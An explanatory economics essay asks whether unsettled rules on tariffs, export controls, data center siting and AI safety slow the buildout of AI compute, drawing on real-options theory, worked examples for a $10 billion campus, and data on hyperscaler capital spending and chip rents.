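# Does Regulatory Uncertainty Slow the Buildout of AI Compute?

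## What is being built and which rules are unsettled

AI compute is the equipment used to train and run AI models: chips, servers, data centers and their power supply. It has become one of the largest areas of private investment in the United States. Spending on data centers, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to estimates in *AI data centers* by the research group Epoch AI.

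Many of the rules that will govern this equipment are not yet final. Governments are still debating import taxes on chips, which countries may buy them, where data centers may be built, who pays for their electricity, and what developers of the most advanced AI may do with the equipment. Regulatory uncertainty means not knowing which rule will apply, when, or to whom. A company has to decide this year whether to put up a building that it will run for decades under rules that are not yet written. How much of any slowdown comes from that uncertainty, and how much from the cost of the rules themselves?

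### How much the companies are spending

A few companies that run data centers on the largest scale, known as hyperscalers, do much of the building. Their capital spending, which covers long-lived assets but not wages or electricity, is the usual measure of the buildout. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the 2026 spending forecasts that four of them gave investors at the start of the year and again in October.

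| Company | 2026 plan, as of January | 2026 plan, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Alphabet's spending is rising faster than the average. It spent $52.5 billion in 2024 and in October 2025 planned to spend $91–93 billion that year, according to The Star's *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025). Its 2026 plan is more than double that. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that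 adding SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, brings the 2026 total to as much as $828 billion.

These totals are a loose measure of AI compute. They include spending that has little to do with it. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion total in the third quarter. The totals also leave out promises the companies have already made. Alphabet ended that quarter with $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases not yet begun and other obligations. Meta owns only a fifth of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, expected to cost $41 billion, but it will pay to lease them starting in 2028 and 2029.

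Companies raised their spending plans during a year in which the rules stayed unsettled, but spending might have risen faster without that uncertainty. The only cut in the table's later column was $5 billion off Microsoft's July figure of $175 billion. The company blamed late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

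### From chipmaking tool to power connection

The supply chain starts with the machines that make chips. The most complex ones print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. Buyers typically wait a year or more for one. Chipmakers write most tools off over roughly five to eight years, though many run for much longer, and companies buy and sell older models second-hand. A company that abandons a project can therefore recover some of what it spent on these machines, provided export controls leave it enough buyers.

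The tools go into a fabrication plant, or fab. A large fab holds some 2,000 of them, each with about 50 connections for power, gases and other utilities, according to Semiconductor Digest. Exyte, an engineering firm that builds fabs, says it takes 38 months to get from permits and design to the start of production in the United States, 34 in Europe and about 20 in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports that Exyte attributes the American figure to slow permits and construction that does not run around the clock.

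An older and broader count shows a much smaller gap between the United States and Taiwan. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied 635 fabs from 1990 to 2020 and found that they took an average of 682 days from groundbreaking to production, with averages of 736 days in the United States and 654 in Taiwan. That is a gap of under three months, compared with a year and a half in Exyte's figures. Part of the discrepancy is probably because CSET starts counting at groundbreaking, while Exyte includes the permits and design that come before it. CSET's average also covers three decades of plants, many of them smaller than today's. Unpredictability enters at the permitting stage. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* quotes a 2017 White House report that described the American permitting process as potentially "slow, unpredictable, and lacking in transparency" and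 noted that fabs are especially exposed because they take so long to build.

A fab's shell lasts for decades but is useful for little except making chips, so a company that stops halfway loses most of what it spent on construction. That loss matters more in the United States, where construction costs about twice as much as in Taiwan while tools cost about the same. Few companies have taken this risk on a large scale so far. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has more than 90% of its capacity in Taiwan.

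Finished chips go into servers, which reach operation faster than anything else in the chain. Epoch AI allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, including the interior fit-out and installing the server racks and network. How long a server then stays useful is disputed. Alphabet assumes six years. The investor Michael Burry considers the industry's assumptions too generous and estimates that the largest companies will understate their depreciation, the yearly charge for wear and ageing, by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, takes neither side, because the fact that an old chip still works does not prove that it earned its cost. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable.

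The hardware rarely fails. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, found that two research systems had replaced only six cards between them, a rate below 1% a year, and that Google's cloud kept one Nvidia chip model in service until nine years after its launch. Many customers' cards were installed after the launch, so they ran for less than nine years. But Zeoli also argues that a chip earns most of its money early in its life, which matters more to a buyer than when it fails. Owners may not try to sell their old hardware. Schuman (2026), in *The amount of e-waste caused by AI is underestimated*, describes a report from the campaign group BAN, which found that much AI hardware goes out of service prematurely.

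The resale price of a used server depends on why its owner is selling. If one county bans data centers, the owner can truck the servers to another state and lose little but time. But if a national law shrinks the whole industry, every owner will want to sell at once, and the only buyers will be companies with the same problem. Ordinary resale prices are therefore a poor guide to what servers would sell for after such a law.

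The data center is the building and the electrical and cooling systems inside it. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. It counts from when satellite images or permits show construction beginning, so its figure excludes the time spent finding land and negotiating with utilities. Quartz (2026) reported that xAI was aiming to bring its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, in 12 months. Alphabet gives its data center assets useful lives of seven to 40 years.

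The last component is the connection to the grid, for which a large new customer in a crowded region can wait several years. Some builders install their own gas turbines instead. Lists of pending requests make the shortage look worse than it is because developers file speculative and duplicate requests, as ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers and What to Do About Them* emphasizes. The wires and transformers last for decades. An owner who gives up on AI cannot move them, but a site with power already connected is worth a good deal to the next buyer. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips*, a stockbroker's newsletter, compares such a site to an old mill, valuable more for its power and water connections than for its walls.

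### How the cost divides

The brokerage Bernstein estimates that building one gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs around $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had given a figure of $50–60 billion, and Bernstein suspects that Nvidia had future, more expensive chips in mind. Bernstein counts $3.4 million of computing hardware and $2.5 million of physical infrastructure per rack of servers, so hardware makes up about 58% of the total.

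Company accounts give similar figures. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet put about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centers. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that Microsoft's split a year earlier was closer to even, but the share for long-lived assets included leases on large sites.

The rack figures imply that about $20 billion of Bernstein's $35 billion goes to servers, which can be moved, and about $15 billion to things that mostly cannot. Servers have the shorter life, so the lifetime assumed for them largely determines the yearly cost. Epoch AI converts each purchase into an equal yearly charge with a standard formula, r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the cost of capital and n the lifetime in years. Each dollar spent on servers then costs about 24 cents a year, and each dollar spent on buildings about 13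 cents. A one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, including electricity. That rises to about $13 billion if the servers last only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. This range of about $6 billion a year for one site comes from technical and commercial uncertainty that legislation cannot resolve.

### The four kinds of unsettled rule

Tariffs, which are taxes on imports, raise the price of imported chips, servers, chipmaking tools and building materials. It is unsettled which products they will cover, at what rates, and which companies will be exempt.

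Export controls determine who may buy advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Trump administration set aside the Biden administration's plan to require licences for sales to much of the world and allowed some Nvidia and AMD chips into China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*, a survey by the law firm A&O Shearman.

Local building and power rules determine whether a data center can be built on a given site and what its electricity costs. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, was reportedly considering a temporary halt to new ones in mid-2026. That July, members of Congress introduced several data center bills, including one that would ban AI data centers from federal land. Fierce Network lists the bills in *Hyperscalers face growing investor doubts over AI data center spending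 spree* and doubts that many will pass.

Safety law for advanced AI could require tests or licences before a company trains or releases a powerful model, or could forbid some training. It would affect the compute buildout through demand, since a developer that is not allowed to train a larger model needs fewer chips.

The law firm A&O Shearman describes contracts in which data center operators and their tenants agree how to split the cost of regulatory changes. These clauses shift the risk from one company to another but don't reduce it.

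Investors also worry about things other than rules. Fierce Network reports that buyers bid for 4.7 times the amount on offer when Alphabet raised money in February 2026, but only 1.6 times when Amazon did in July. The analysts it quotes mainly asked whether revenue would ever catch up with spending. Those doubts would remain even if every rule on the list were final, so any estimate of the effect of regulatory uncertainty has to exclude their effect.

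### The level effect and the uncertainty effect

Suppose each baker in a town is considering buying a second oven, which must be built into the wall and cannot be resold. The town council passes a levy of $1,000 a year on every extra oven, and some bakers drop the plan because the oven would no longer be profitable. This lost investment is an example of the level effect, the change in investment caused by a rule's average expected cost. The effect remains even when everyone knows that cost exactly.

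Now suppose instead that the council will vote in June, and that no levy and a levy of $2,000 are equally likely. The average is still $1,000, but some bakers who would have installed an oven under a certain $1,000 levy now wait until June, because they would regret installing one if the $2,000 levy passed. These delayed installations are the uncertainty effect, the further change in investment caused by the spread of possible rules around the same average.

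Let I₀ be investment with no rule, I₁ investment under a rule whose cost is certain, and I₂ investment under an uncertain rule with the same average cost. The level effect is I₁ − I₀ and the uncertainty effect is I₂ − I₁, but observers at best see their sum, I₂ − I₀. The uncertainty effect can also be positive. For example, if the bakers expect the council to exempt ovens already in place, some will hurry to install one before June.

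Settling a rule removes the uncertainty effect even if the rule remains expensive to comply with, but reducing the level effect requires a cheaper rule. A government that confuses the two effects may rush to finalize a bad rule, or weaken a good one that companies only wanted finalized.

News about a rule usually changes both how strict companies expect it to be and how uncertain they are about it, so the two effects are hard to separate in practice. If a 50% tariff on servers has a one-in-ten chance of happening, the average expected tariff is 5% and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15 percentage points. If the chance rises to one in two, the average rises to 25% and the spread to 25 points, so a company that cuts its orders may be reacting to either. If the chance then rises to nine in ten, the average rises to 45% but the spread falls back to 15 points. Companies that cut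 orders again are then responding to a tariff they expect to pay, although a newspaper would very likely attribute the cut to "tariff uncertainty".

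## Why an unsettled rule can make waiting worthwhile

The bakers who wait for the council's vote give up a few months of extra bread to avoid an oven they might regret. Since around 1980, economists have had a theory of when waiting like this is worthwhile. It starts from cases where a decision to wait can be reversed but a decision to invest cannot. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) gives the example of a canal through Everglades National Park. A government that puts off the canal can still dig it later, but it cannot bring the wetland back after digging. The canal therefore makes sense only if its benefits exceed its costs by some margin.

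The same holds for irreversible investment by a company, meaning spending that it cannot recover by selling the asset if the project disappoints. The option to wait is the value of being able to delay such an investment until more is known. The theory is called real options, by analogy with finance, where a call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A company with the land, power and money for a data center campus holds something similar, because it can pay to build the campus or wait. Breaking ground uses up that option. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, counts the lost option as a cost of the project. The usual business-school rule, which is to build whenever value exceeds cost, leaves it out. Dixit and Pindyck gave the theory its first book-length treatment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

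### A $10 billion campus

Suppose a campus costs $10 billion and the government will settle a rule in a year. A lenient version would make the campus worth $16 billion, a strict version would make it worth $8 billion, and the two are equally likely. The company discounts future money at 10% a year.

If it builds now, it pays $10 billion for a campus worth $12 billion on average, a gain of $2 billion. If it waits, it will build only under the lenient version. It then gains $6 billion, but only half the time and a year later:

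0.5 × (16 − 10) / 1.10 = $2.73 billion

Waiting is worth $0.73 billion more, so the company waits, even though the campus would be profitable on average today.

The $0.73 billion is the net result of one loss and two gains from waiting. A company that waits loses the $1.09 billion the campus would earn in its first year, before the rule arrives. That income is part of the campus's $12 billion value today, and the average of next year's two values makes up the other $10.91 billion in today's money. But waiting also delays the $10 billion of spending by a year, which saves $0.91 billion. And if the strict version is adopted, the company avoids having paid $10 billion for a campus worth $8 billion. Avoiding a 50% chance of that $2 billion loss, discounted by a year, is worth another $0.91 billion.

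If the government instead announces a middle version today that fixes the value of the campus at $12 billion, building now gains $2 billion. Waiting a year gains the same $2 billion later, which is worth $1.82 billion today, so the company builds at once. The average value is $12 billion in both cases, so uncertainty causes the entire year's delay when the rule is unsettled.

The level effect in this example depends on what the campus would be worth with no rule. If that is $16 billion, the certain middle version lowers its value by $4 billion but doesn't stop or delay it. A certain rule that left the campus worth $9 billion would lead the owner to cancel it, even without uncertainty. A company that waits, sees the strict version pass and gives up is also reacting to a rule it knows, and it would have regretted building earlier.

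Pindyck gives an example with the same structure, a widget factory that costs $800 to build. A widget sells for $100 now, and its price will change to either $150 or $50. Building now gains $300, compared with $386 for waiting. If the owner had to build now or never, they would build immediately, since building would not mean giving up the option to wait.

Neither example depends on fear of risk. Suppose an insurer agreed to pay the campus owner $4 billion under the strict version in exchange for $4 billion under the lenient one. The campus would then be worth $12 billion either way, and building now would still gain only $2 billion, against $2.73 billion for waiting. Insurance spreads the loss, but only waiting avoids putting $10 billion into an asset worth $8 billion.

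Pindyck concludes that stable and credible policy may do more than tax incentives to encourage investment. To get construction of the campus started this year, the government would have to offer a subsidy of more than $0.73 billion if the offer expired before the rule arrived, or more than $1.33 billion if the company could still collect it next year. If the government instead committed today to the middle version of the rule, construction would start this year without a subsidy.

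The decision also depends on how much the company could recover from a failed project. It would build now if it could sell the campus for at least $9.6 billion after bad news. That is a high resale price for a campus that cost $10 billion, even though more than half of the money goes into servers that the owner can move elsewhere. Pindyck notes that even new computers resell for well below their purchase price, and a strict national rule would push resale prices lower still.

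### The bad news principle

Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) derives a general version of this comparison. An investor should go ahead only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that next period's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. The size of any possible good news does not enter the calculation. Economists now call this the bad news principle, and the 1983 journal version states it more sharply.

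It is easiest to see with an interest rate of zero and no first-year income. The two choices for the campus, in billions of dollars, are then:

Build now: 0.5 × (16 − 10) + 0.5 × (8 − 10) = 3 − 1 = 2

Wait: 0.5 × (16 − 10) = 3

The lenient outcome adds 3 to both lines, because the company ends up with the campus either way. The strict outcome appears only in the first line and accounts for the entire difference. If the lenient version made the campus worth $100 billion, building now would gain the company $44 billion and waiting would gain it $45 billion, so waiting would still be better by $1 billion. Bernanke likewise concludes that it can be right to postpone a project of arbitrarily large value while going ahead with one that is barely profitable.

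The project's value after good news does not affect the choice between building now and waiting, even when the interest rate is positive. *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) shows this for a project whose profits rise and fall over many periods. That value appears on both sides of the comparison, discounted by the same factor, so it cancels. The choice then depends on whether the profit lost during the delay exceeds the saving from paying the construction cost later or never. Bernanke's principle holds "given the current return", so the income available before the news, $1.09 billion in the campus example, still counts.

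A government that wants to limit delay can therefore do more by improving the strict version of the rule than the lenient one. Adding a tax credit to the lenient version, for example, makes the campus more valuable but does not bring construction forward. If officials could credibly rule out anything that left the campus worth less than $9.6 billion, the company would stop waiting, even though it would still not know which version was coming. Making the strict version less likely also works, but it takes a large change in the odds. If the campus is worth $16 billion under the lenient version and $8 billion under the strict one, the chance of the lenient version has to pass 90% before the company builds now.

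The principle also applies to regulations that reduce only high profits. Maoz shows that such a regulation, for example a ceiling set well above the price at which firms invest, does not change that price. By this reasoning, a windfall tax on unusually profitable data centers would not delay construction, as long as everyone believed it would never extend to ordinary ones.

In *Investment under Uncertainty: Testing the Options Model with Professional Traders*, List and Haigh gave students and professional traders laboratory versions of this choice and found that their behavior broadly matched the theory. The experiment is only modest support, because a laboratory choice differs greatly from a company board's decision about a campus.

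### When the answer is years away

The company in the example knows that the rule will arrive in a year. Many rules have no such date, and the theory gives a perhaps surprising answer for them. Suppose the campus keeps earning $1.09 billion a year for as long as the rule is unsettled. Building now still gains $2 billion on average. Waiting N years for the rule gains 3 / 1.10^N billion, which comes to:

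| Years until the rule is settled | Gain from waiting | Gain from building now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.73 billion | $2 billion |
| 2 | $2.48 billion | $2 billion |
| 3 | $2.25 billion | $2 billion |
| 4 | $2.05 billion | $2 billion |
| 5 | $1.86 billion | $2 billion |

A company that expects the rule to be settled within four years waits, while one that expects it to take five years builds now, even though the rule is equally uncertain in both cases. According to Bernanke, uncertainty that nobody expects to shrink soon does not affect the decision. A legislature that has argued about a bill for a decade, with no vote expected soon, may therefore delay less construction than one that has scheduled a vote for the spring.

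Bernanke's main example is a country that imports energy and learns that the exporters have formed a cartel. Investors can buy energy-intensive equipment, which earns the most if the cartel collapses, or energy-efficient equipment, which earns a moderate return either way. At first they expect a collapse and keep buying energy-intensive equipment. As the cartel survives, they become unsure and may stop investing, even though both kinds of equipment are certain to earn something and idle money earns nothing. Once the cartel looks permanent, they spend everything they have saved on energy-efficient equipment.

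Both kinds of equipment are worth having in this example, and investors wait only because they might pick the wrong one. Higher returns can even make waiting more likely if they widen the gap in returns between the right choice and the wrong one. A developer choosing between two countries for a campus, with export rules pending in both, could be in the same position.

### The threshold formula

In the campus example, all the news arrives on one day. McDonald and Siegel solved the case in which news arrives continuously and never stops. The project's value, V, moves up and down at random, like a share price, and the cost of building it, I, is fixed. The company watches V and chooses the level, V*, at which it will build.

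*A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) compares choosing when to invest to a shopkeeper setting a price. A higher price earns more on each sale but brings fewer sales. Similarly, if a company waits for a project's value to reach a higher threshold V* before paying the investment cost I, it makes a larger profit, V* − I, but has to wait longer for it, so the profit is worth less today. If the project is now worth V₀, the expected discount factor for the wait is (V₀/V*)^β, where β is greater than 1 and depends on interest rates and volatility. The company picks the V* that maximizes (V* − I) × (V₀/V*)^β.

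Here is the calculation for a $10 billion campus that is currently worth exactly $10 billion, with β equal to 2:

| Build when the campus is worth | Profit at that point | Expected discount factor | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| $15 billion | $5 billion | 0.44 | $2.2 billion |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | 0.25 | $2.5 billion |
| $30 billion | $20 billion | 0.11 | $2.2 billion |

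The best choice is to wait for $20 billion. The right to build is worth $2.5 billion today, although building today would earn nothing. In general, the best threshold is

V* = β/(β − 1) × I

with

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² )

In this formula, r is the risk-free interest rate, the return on a safe investment such as a government bond. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in the project's value. The cost of waiting, δ, is the share of the project's value lost in a year of delay, through missed income, ageing hardware or rivals moving first. A higher δ raises β, which lowers the threshold toward I.

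Pindyck sets both r and δ at 4%, so the r − δ terms are zero and β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²). At 20% volatility, 2r/σ² is 0.08/0.04 = 2, so β is 2 and the project must be worth 2.0 times its cost. At 40% volatility, β falls to 1.37 and the required value rises to 3.7 times the cost, or $37 billion for the $10 billion campus. Pindyck considers volatility of 20% to 30% conservative for many projects. The journal version of McDonald and Siegel's paper (1986) also found that, for reasonable values, waiting is worthwhile until benefits are twice the cost.

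Higher volatility makes the right to build more valuable, but it also leads companies to build less. Pindyck uses this to explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for offshore leases while cutting back on developing them. Oil prices had fallen, but the companies had also become less sure where prices would go. For the same reason, a data center developer today might buy land and apply for a grid connection but postpone construction. A rush for sites is therefore weak evidence that uncertainty isn't slowing construction.

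### Why a pending rule fits the formula poorly

Rules don't move like share prices, so it can be misleading to treat regulatory uncertainty as extra volatility by raising σ a few points and recalculating the threshold. Hassett and Metcalf (1994), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, point out that tax rates tend to stay the same for years and then change in large jumps, and in their model such jumps speed investment up. The likelihood of a jump then matters a great deal, but the formula doesn't include it.

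The formula can be far off, as the campus example shows. The two possible values are $4 billion above and below $12 billion, which is a volatility of 33% for that year. With the interest rate and the cost of waiting both near 10%, the formula gives a threshold of about 2.1 times cost. The direct calculation gives a threshold of only 1.4, because a campus worth $12 billion on average is worth building now if it costs less than $8.67 billion.

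The two differ because the formula applies 33% volatility to every future year, so there is always more news to wait for. After a vote there is no more news about that rule, so the threshold drops back to cost and any campus worth more than $10 billion gets built. A company that still demanded twice its cost after the vote would be making a mistake.

McDonald and Siegel say that their model leaves out options that expire on a known date, for which they could find no exact formula. A permit that lapses or a tax credit with a cut-off date is such an option. They treat a sudden fall to zero separately, as a risk that the opportunity disappears at an unknown time, and a higher risk lowers the threshold. The formula is still a good guide to changes in demand for computing, which happen gradually, but the two-outcome calculation is better for a pending rule.

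### Projects held back, then built in a burst

The campus example covers one project. Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, models a firm that has a steady stream of projects and faces a single change in the tax rate on a known date. The firm knows the possible rates and their probabilities. It can build each project immediately or hold it back. It also chooses how much money to put into each project and cannot change that amount later.

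Stokey proves that the firm always stops investing for some time before the date, unless it already knows the new rate. Delaying a project from just before the date to just after it costs almost nothing and lets the firm choose the right size for the actual tax rate. The pause is short if the possible rates are close together, and if the date is far away, it doesn't begin until nearer the time. Stokey also shows that if the change could come at any moment but is unlikely enough to come soon, the firm never holds projects back, which agrees with Bernanke's point about distant answers.

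In Stokey's numerical example the tax rate is 20%, and in six months it will rise to either 22% or 42%, with roughly equal chances. The firm immediately stops investing for the full six months, while its existing equipment wears out. It pays its spare cash to shareholders until about six weeks before the change, when it begins to save. If the rate rises to 42%, the firm builds all its delayed projects on a small scale and has cash left over. If the rate rises to 22%, it builds on a larger scale, runs out of cash and finishes the remaining projects soon afterwards.

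The firm builds in a burst even after bad news, though a smaller one. Whether the news is good or bad, its stock of equipment then follows nearly the same path as if it had known the new rate all along. Being able to store projects recovers about 42% of what the firm would gain from knowing the rate in advance, although Stokey concedes that the gain is small in this example.

Researchers can use this to tell the two effects apart in data. If uncertainty caused a slump, investment should rebound once the government settles the rule, and most of the missing investment was only delayed. If investment stays low afterwards, the more likely cause is the cost of the rule itself. The test is imperfect because a tax cut that firms know is coming can also make them wait. Stokey constructs a case in which a firm saves its projects until the lower rate takes effect.

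The result depends heavily on Stokey's explicit assumption that each project belongs to one firm and will still be available later. If several firms could build the same project, each would hurry to build first instead of waiting. Some inputs to AI compute fit the assumption well. For example, only the company that owns a site and holds its grid connection can build there. Customers fit it less well, because any rival can compete for them, and a company that delays its campus for a year may lose them to one that has already built.

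## What waiting costs a builder of AI compute

In the campus example, a company that waits a year for the rule loses the first year's income but can then build a campus as valuable as the one it could have built right away. This may understate the cost of waiting, because a campus that opens late may be worth less.

Suppose a year's delay also destroys 10% of the campus's value. Under the lenient version of the rule, the company then gets a campus worth $14.4 billion instead of $16 billion, and waiting is worth

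0.5 × (14.4 − 10) / 1.10 = $2.0 billion

Building now also gains $2 billion, so the two choices are equal. If delay destroys more than 10%, the company builds at once, even though the rule is still unsettled. At 20%, for example, waiting is worth only $1.27 billion. The company also misses first-year income worth about 9% of the campus's $12 billion value, so waiting costs about 18% in total at the break-even point.

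The threshold formula, in which news arrives continuously, gives a similar picture. With the interest rate at 4%, a project must be worth the following multiples of its cost before the company builds:

| Cost of waiting, per year | 20% volatility | 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 1.29 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 1.12 | 1.46 |
| 30% | 1.08 | 1.3 |

Uncertainty matters much less when waiting is expensive. Doubling volatility adds 1.7 to the required multiple when waiting costs 4% a year, but only about 0.2 when it costs 30%.

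### Rivals who move first

Suppose the campus keeps its value during the year, but there is a 27% chance that a rival builds first and takes all the customers. Waiting is then worth 0.73 × $2.73 billion, or about $2 billion, and the company is again indifferent between building now and waiting. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* distinguishes this sudden loss from competition a firm can see coming, which acts like a higher yearly cost of waiting. Both lead firms to invest earlier.

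Neither version explains why the rival builds when it does. The rival faces the same choice, which strengthens the pressure to build early. If one company plans to build once a campus is worth 1.4 times its cost, the other does better by building at 1.39, and the first then has a reason to build at 1.38. Economists who model several firms with the same opportunity find that this undercutting removes most of the value of the option to wait, so the firms invest when the project is barely profitable.

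AI developers often rent capacity on contracts of four or five years, so a company that builds late may find its best customers unavailable until the 2030s. While capacity is short, however, rivals take few customers from a late builder, and a company that opens a year late still fills its building. In the spring of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, customers had already booked everything due to come online before August or September. Moving first matters most when builders expect the shortage to end.

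A late builder can also have an advantage, since it can buy newer chips that do more computing per dollar. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2023), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, analyze a contest between two firms in which the second to enter has lower costs. Each firm then has a reason to let the other go first, and both enter significantly later.

Until late 2025, most of the industry expected rents for Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, to collapse because its successor, Blackwell, offered much cheaper computing. They held up instead. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* attributes the older chips' lasting value partly to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on rented hardware. Ornn sells chip price data, but SemiAnalysis also found that H100 rents had held up, with customers renewing contracts at the rates they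 had agreed two or three years earlier.

### Slow construction and building in stages

Building a campus takes a year or more, so a company that waits for good news before starting misses the first part of the boom. A company that starts earlier is ready for the boom and can still stop if the news is bad. Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) added construction time to the standard model of investment under uncertainty and found that uncertainty can then make firms invest sooner. Jeon (2024) points out in *Time-to-Build, Regulation, and Investment* that this result depends on the firm being able to abandon the project. The possibility of good news therefore affects when a firm invests, whereas under Bernanke's bad news principle only the possibility of bad news does.

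Companies can abandon most large projects partway because they pay for them in stages. Trigeorgis, in *Real Options*, treats each stage as an option on the next. An oil company pays for exploration, then roads, then a processing plant, and can stop after any of them. A data center's early stages are cheap and slow, while the servers are expensive and relatively quick to install.

Suppose land, permits and a grid connection for the $10 billion campus cost $0.4 billion and take a year. The other $9.6 billion is due when they are finished, just after the rule arrives. If the strict version passes, the company walks away and loses the $0.4 billion. If the lenient version passes, it finishes a campus worth $16 billion. Starting now is therefore worth

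0.5 × (16 − 9.6) / 1.10 − 0.4 = $2.51 billion

A company that waits for the rule before doing anything opens a year later, and its plan is worth $2.46 billion today. Starting now is slightly better, and remains better as long as the first stage costs less than about $0.49 billion, or 5% of the project. If opening late also makes the campus worth 10% less, that break-even cost rises to $1.8 billion. So a company can reasonably spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a site while it waits to order servers.

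Economists disagree about how far construction time favors early investment. Jeon notes that Majd and Pindyck (1987) found the opposite effect in a model that limits how much a firm can spend each year. *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* reworks Bar-Ilan and Strange's model and finds that uncertainty still discourages investment when construction is short. When construction is long, the profit firms require before investing rises with uncertainty at first, then falls. There is some evidence from American copper mines, which take years to open. Jeon describes a study by Marmer and Slade (2018) in which greater uncertainty went with more investment, although the relationship was less simple when they estimated Bar-Ilan and Strange's model directly. If the theory is right, construction time should favor early investment more for a chip factory than for a data center,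 which takes much less time to build.

Jeon also considers a rule that stops a finished project from earning money until a certain date. If the company knows the date and construction will last at least until then, the rule does not change its decision. A two-year ban on switching on new data centers would therefore do little to delay a campus that takes two years to build. A ban on construction would cause more delay because the company could not build while it waited.

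### The first campus as an entry ticket

Some projects are worth building because they make later ones possible. Trigeorgis describes a refinery that uses a new process and looks unprofitable by itself, but could be the first of a series. Kulatilaka and Perotti's *Strategic Growth Options* (1998) extends this idea to competing firms. A firm that invests early can take a larger share of later growth, because rivals stay out or scale back. When this advantage is strong, more uncertainty encourages investment.

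Suppose the site in the campus example has room for a second, identical campus, and only a company that builds the first one now can build the second once the rule is known. The right to the second campus is worth $2.73 billion today, the same as the option to wait, so building now gains $4.73 billion in total. If the rule becomes more uncertain, so that a campus will be worth either $20 billion or $4 billion, waiting and the right to the second campus are each worth $4.55 billion, and building now gains $6.55 billion. The extra uncertainty no longer favors waiting, because it adds the same amount to the value of building now.

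A new company can also build a reputation with its first project. Neoclouds, small cloud firms that mostly rent out AI chips, borrow more easily once they have a record of running large systems, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026). A hyperscaler already has that record and many sites, so one more campus probably adds less to its future opportunities. The exception is a site where power is scarce and only the first builder can expand.

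### What chip rents show

Rental prices are the best public evidence of what AI chips earn, and they have moved in both directions. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that one H100 index fell from 2024 to 2025. SemiAnalysis records a sharp rise in contract prices over the following winter, and IntuitionLabs found that Amazon charged more for reserved H100s in October 2026 than in August. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks list prices by chip generation.

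| Chips and type of price | Earlier rent per hour | Later rent per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, market index (Crosley) | $3.06 (Sept. 2024) | $2.36 (June 2025) | −23% |
| H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 (Oct. 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| H100, reserved at Amazon (IntuitionLabs) | $5.19 (Aug. 2026) | $5.97 (Oct. 2026) | +15% |
| Chips from 2020–2023, list price (Sarı) | $1.35 (Oct. 2024) | $1.60 (Nov. 2026) | +19% |
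| Older chips, list price (Sarı) | $1.77 (Oct. 2024) | $1.06 (Nov. 2026) | −40% |

The rows measure different products, so only the changes within each row mean much. The mix of listings behind Sarı's figures also changed from month to month.

By late November 2026 the market was weakening. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reported that SpaceX cut its rents for Blackwell chips by almost 30% as the AI developer Anthropic returned chips.

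Waiting is expensive when rents are high now and builders expect them to fall. High rents alone don't make it expensive, because a company would lose little by building later if rents were certain to be even higher next year.

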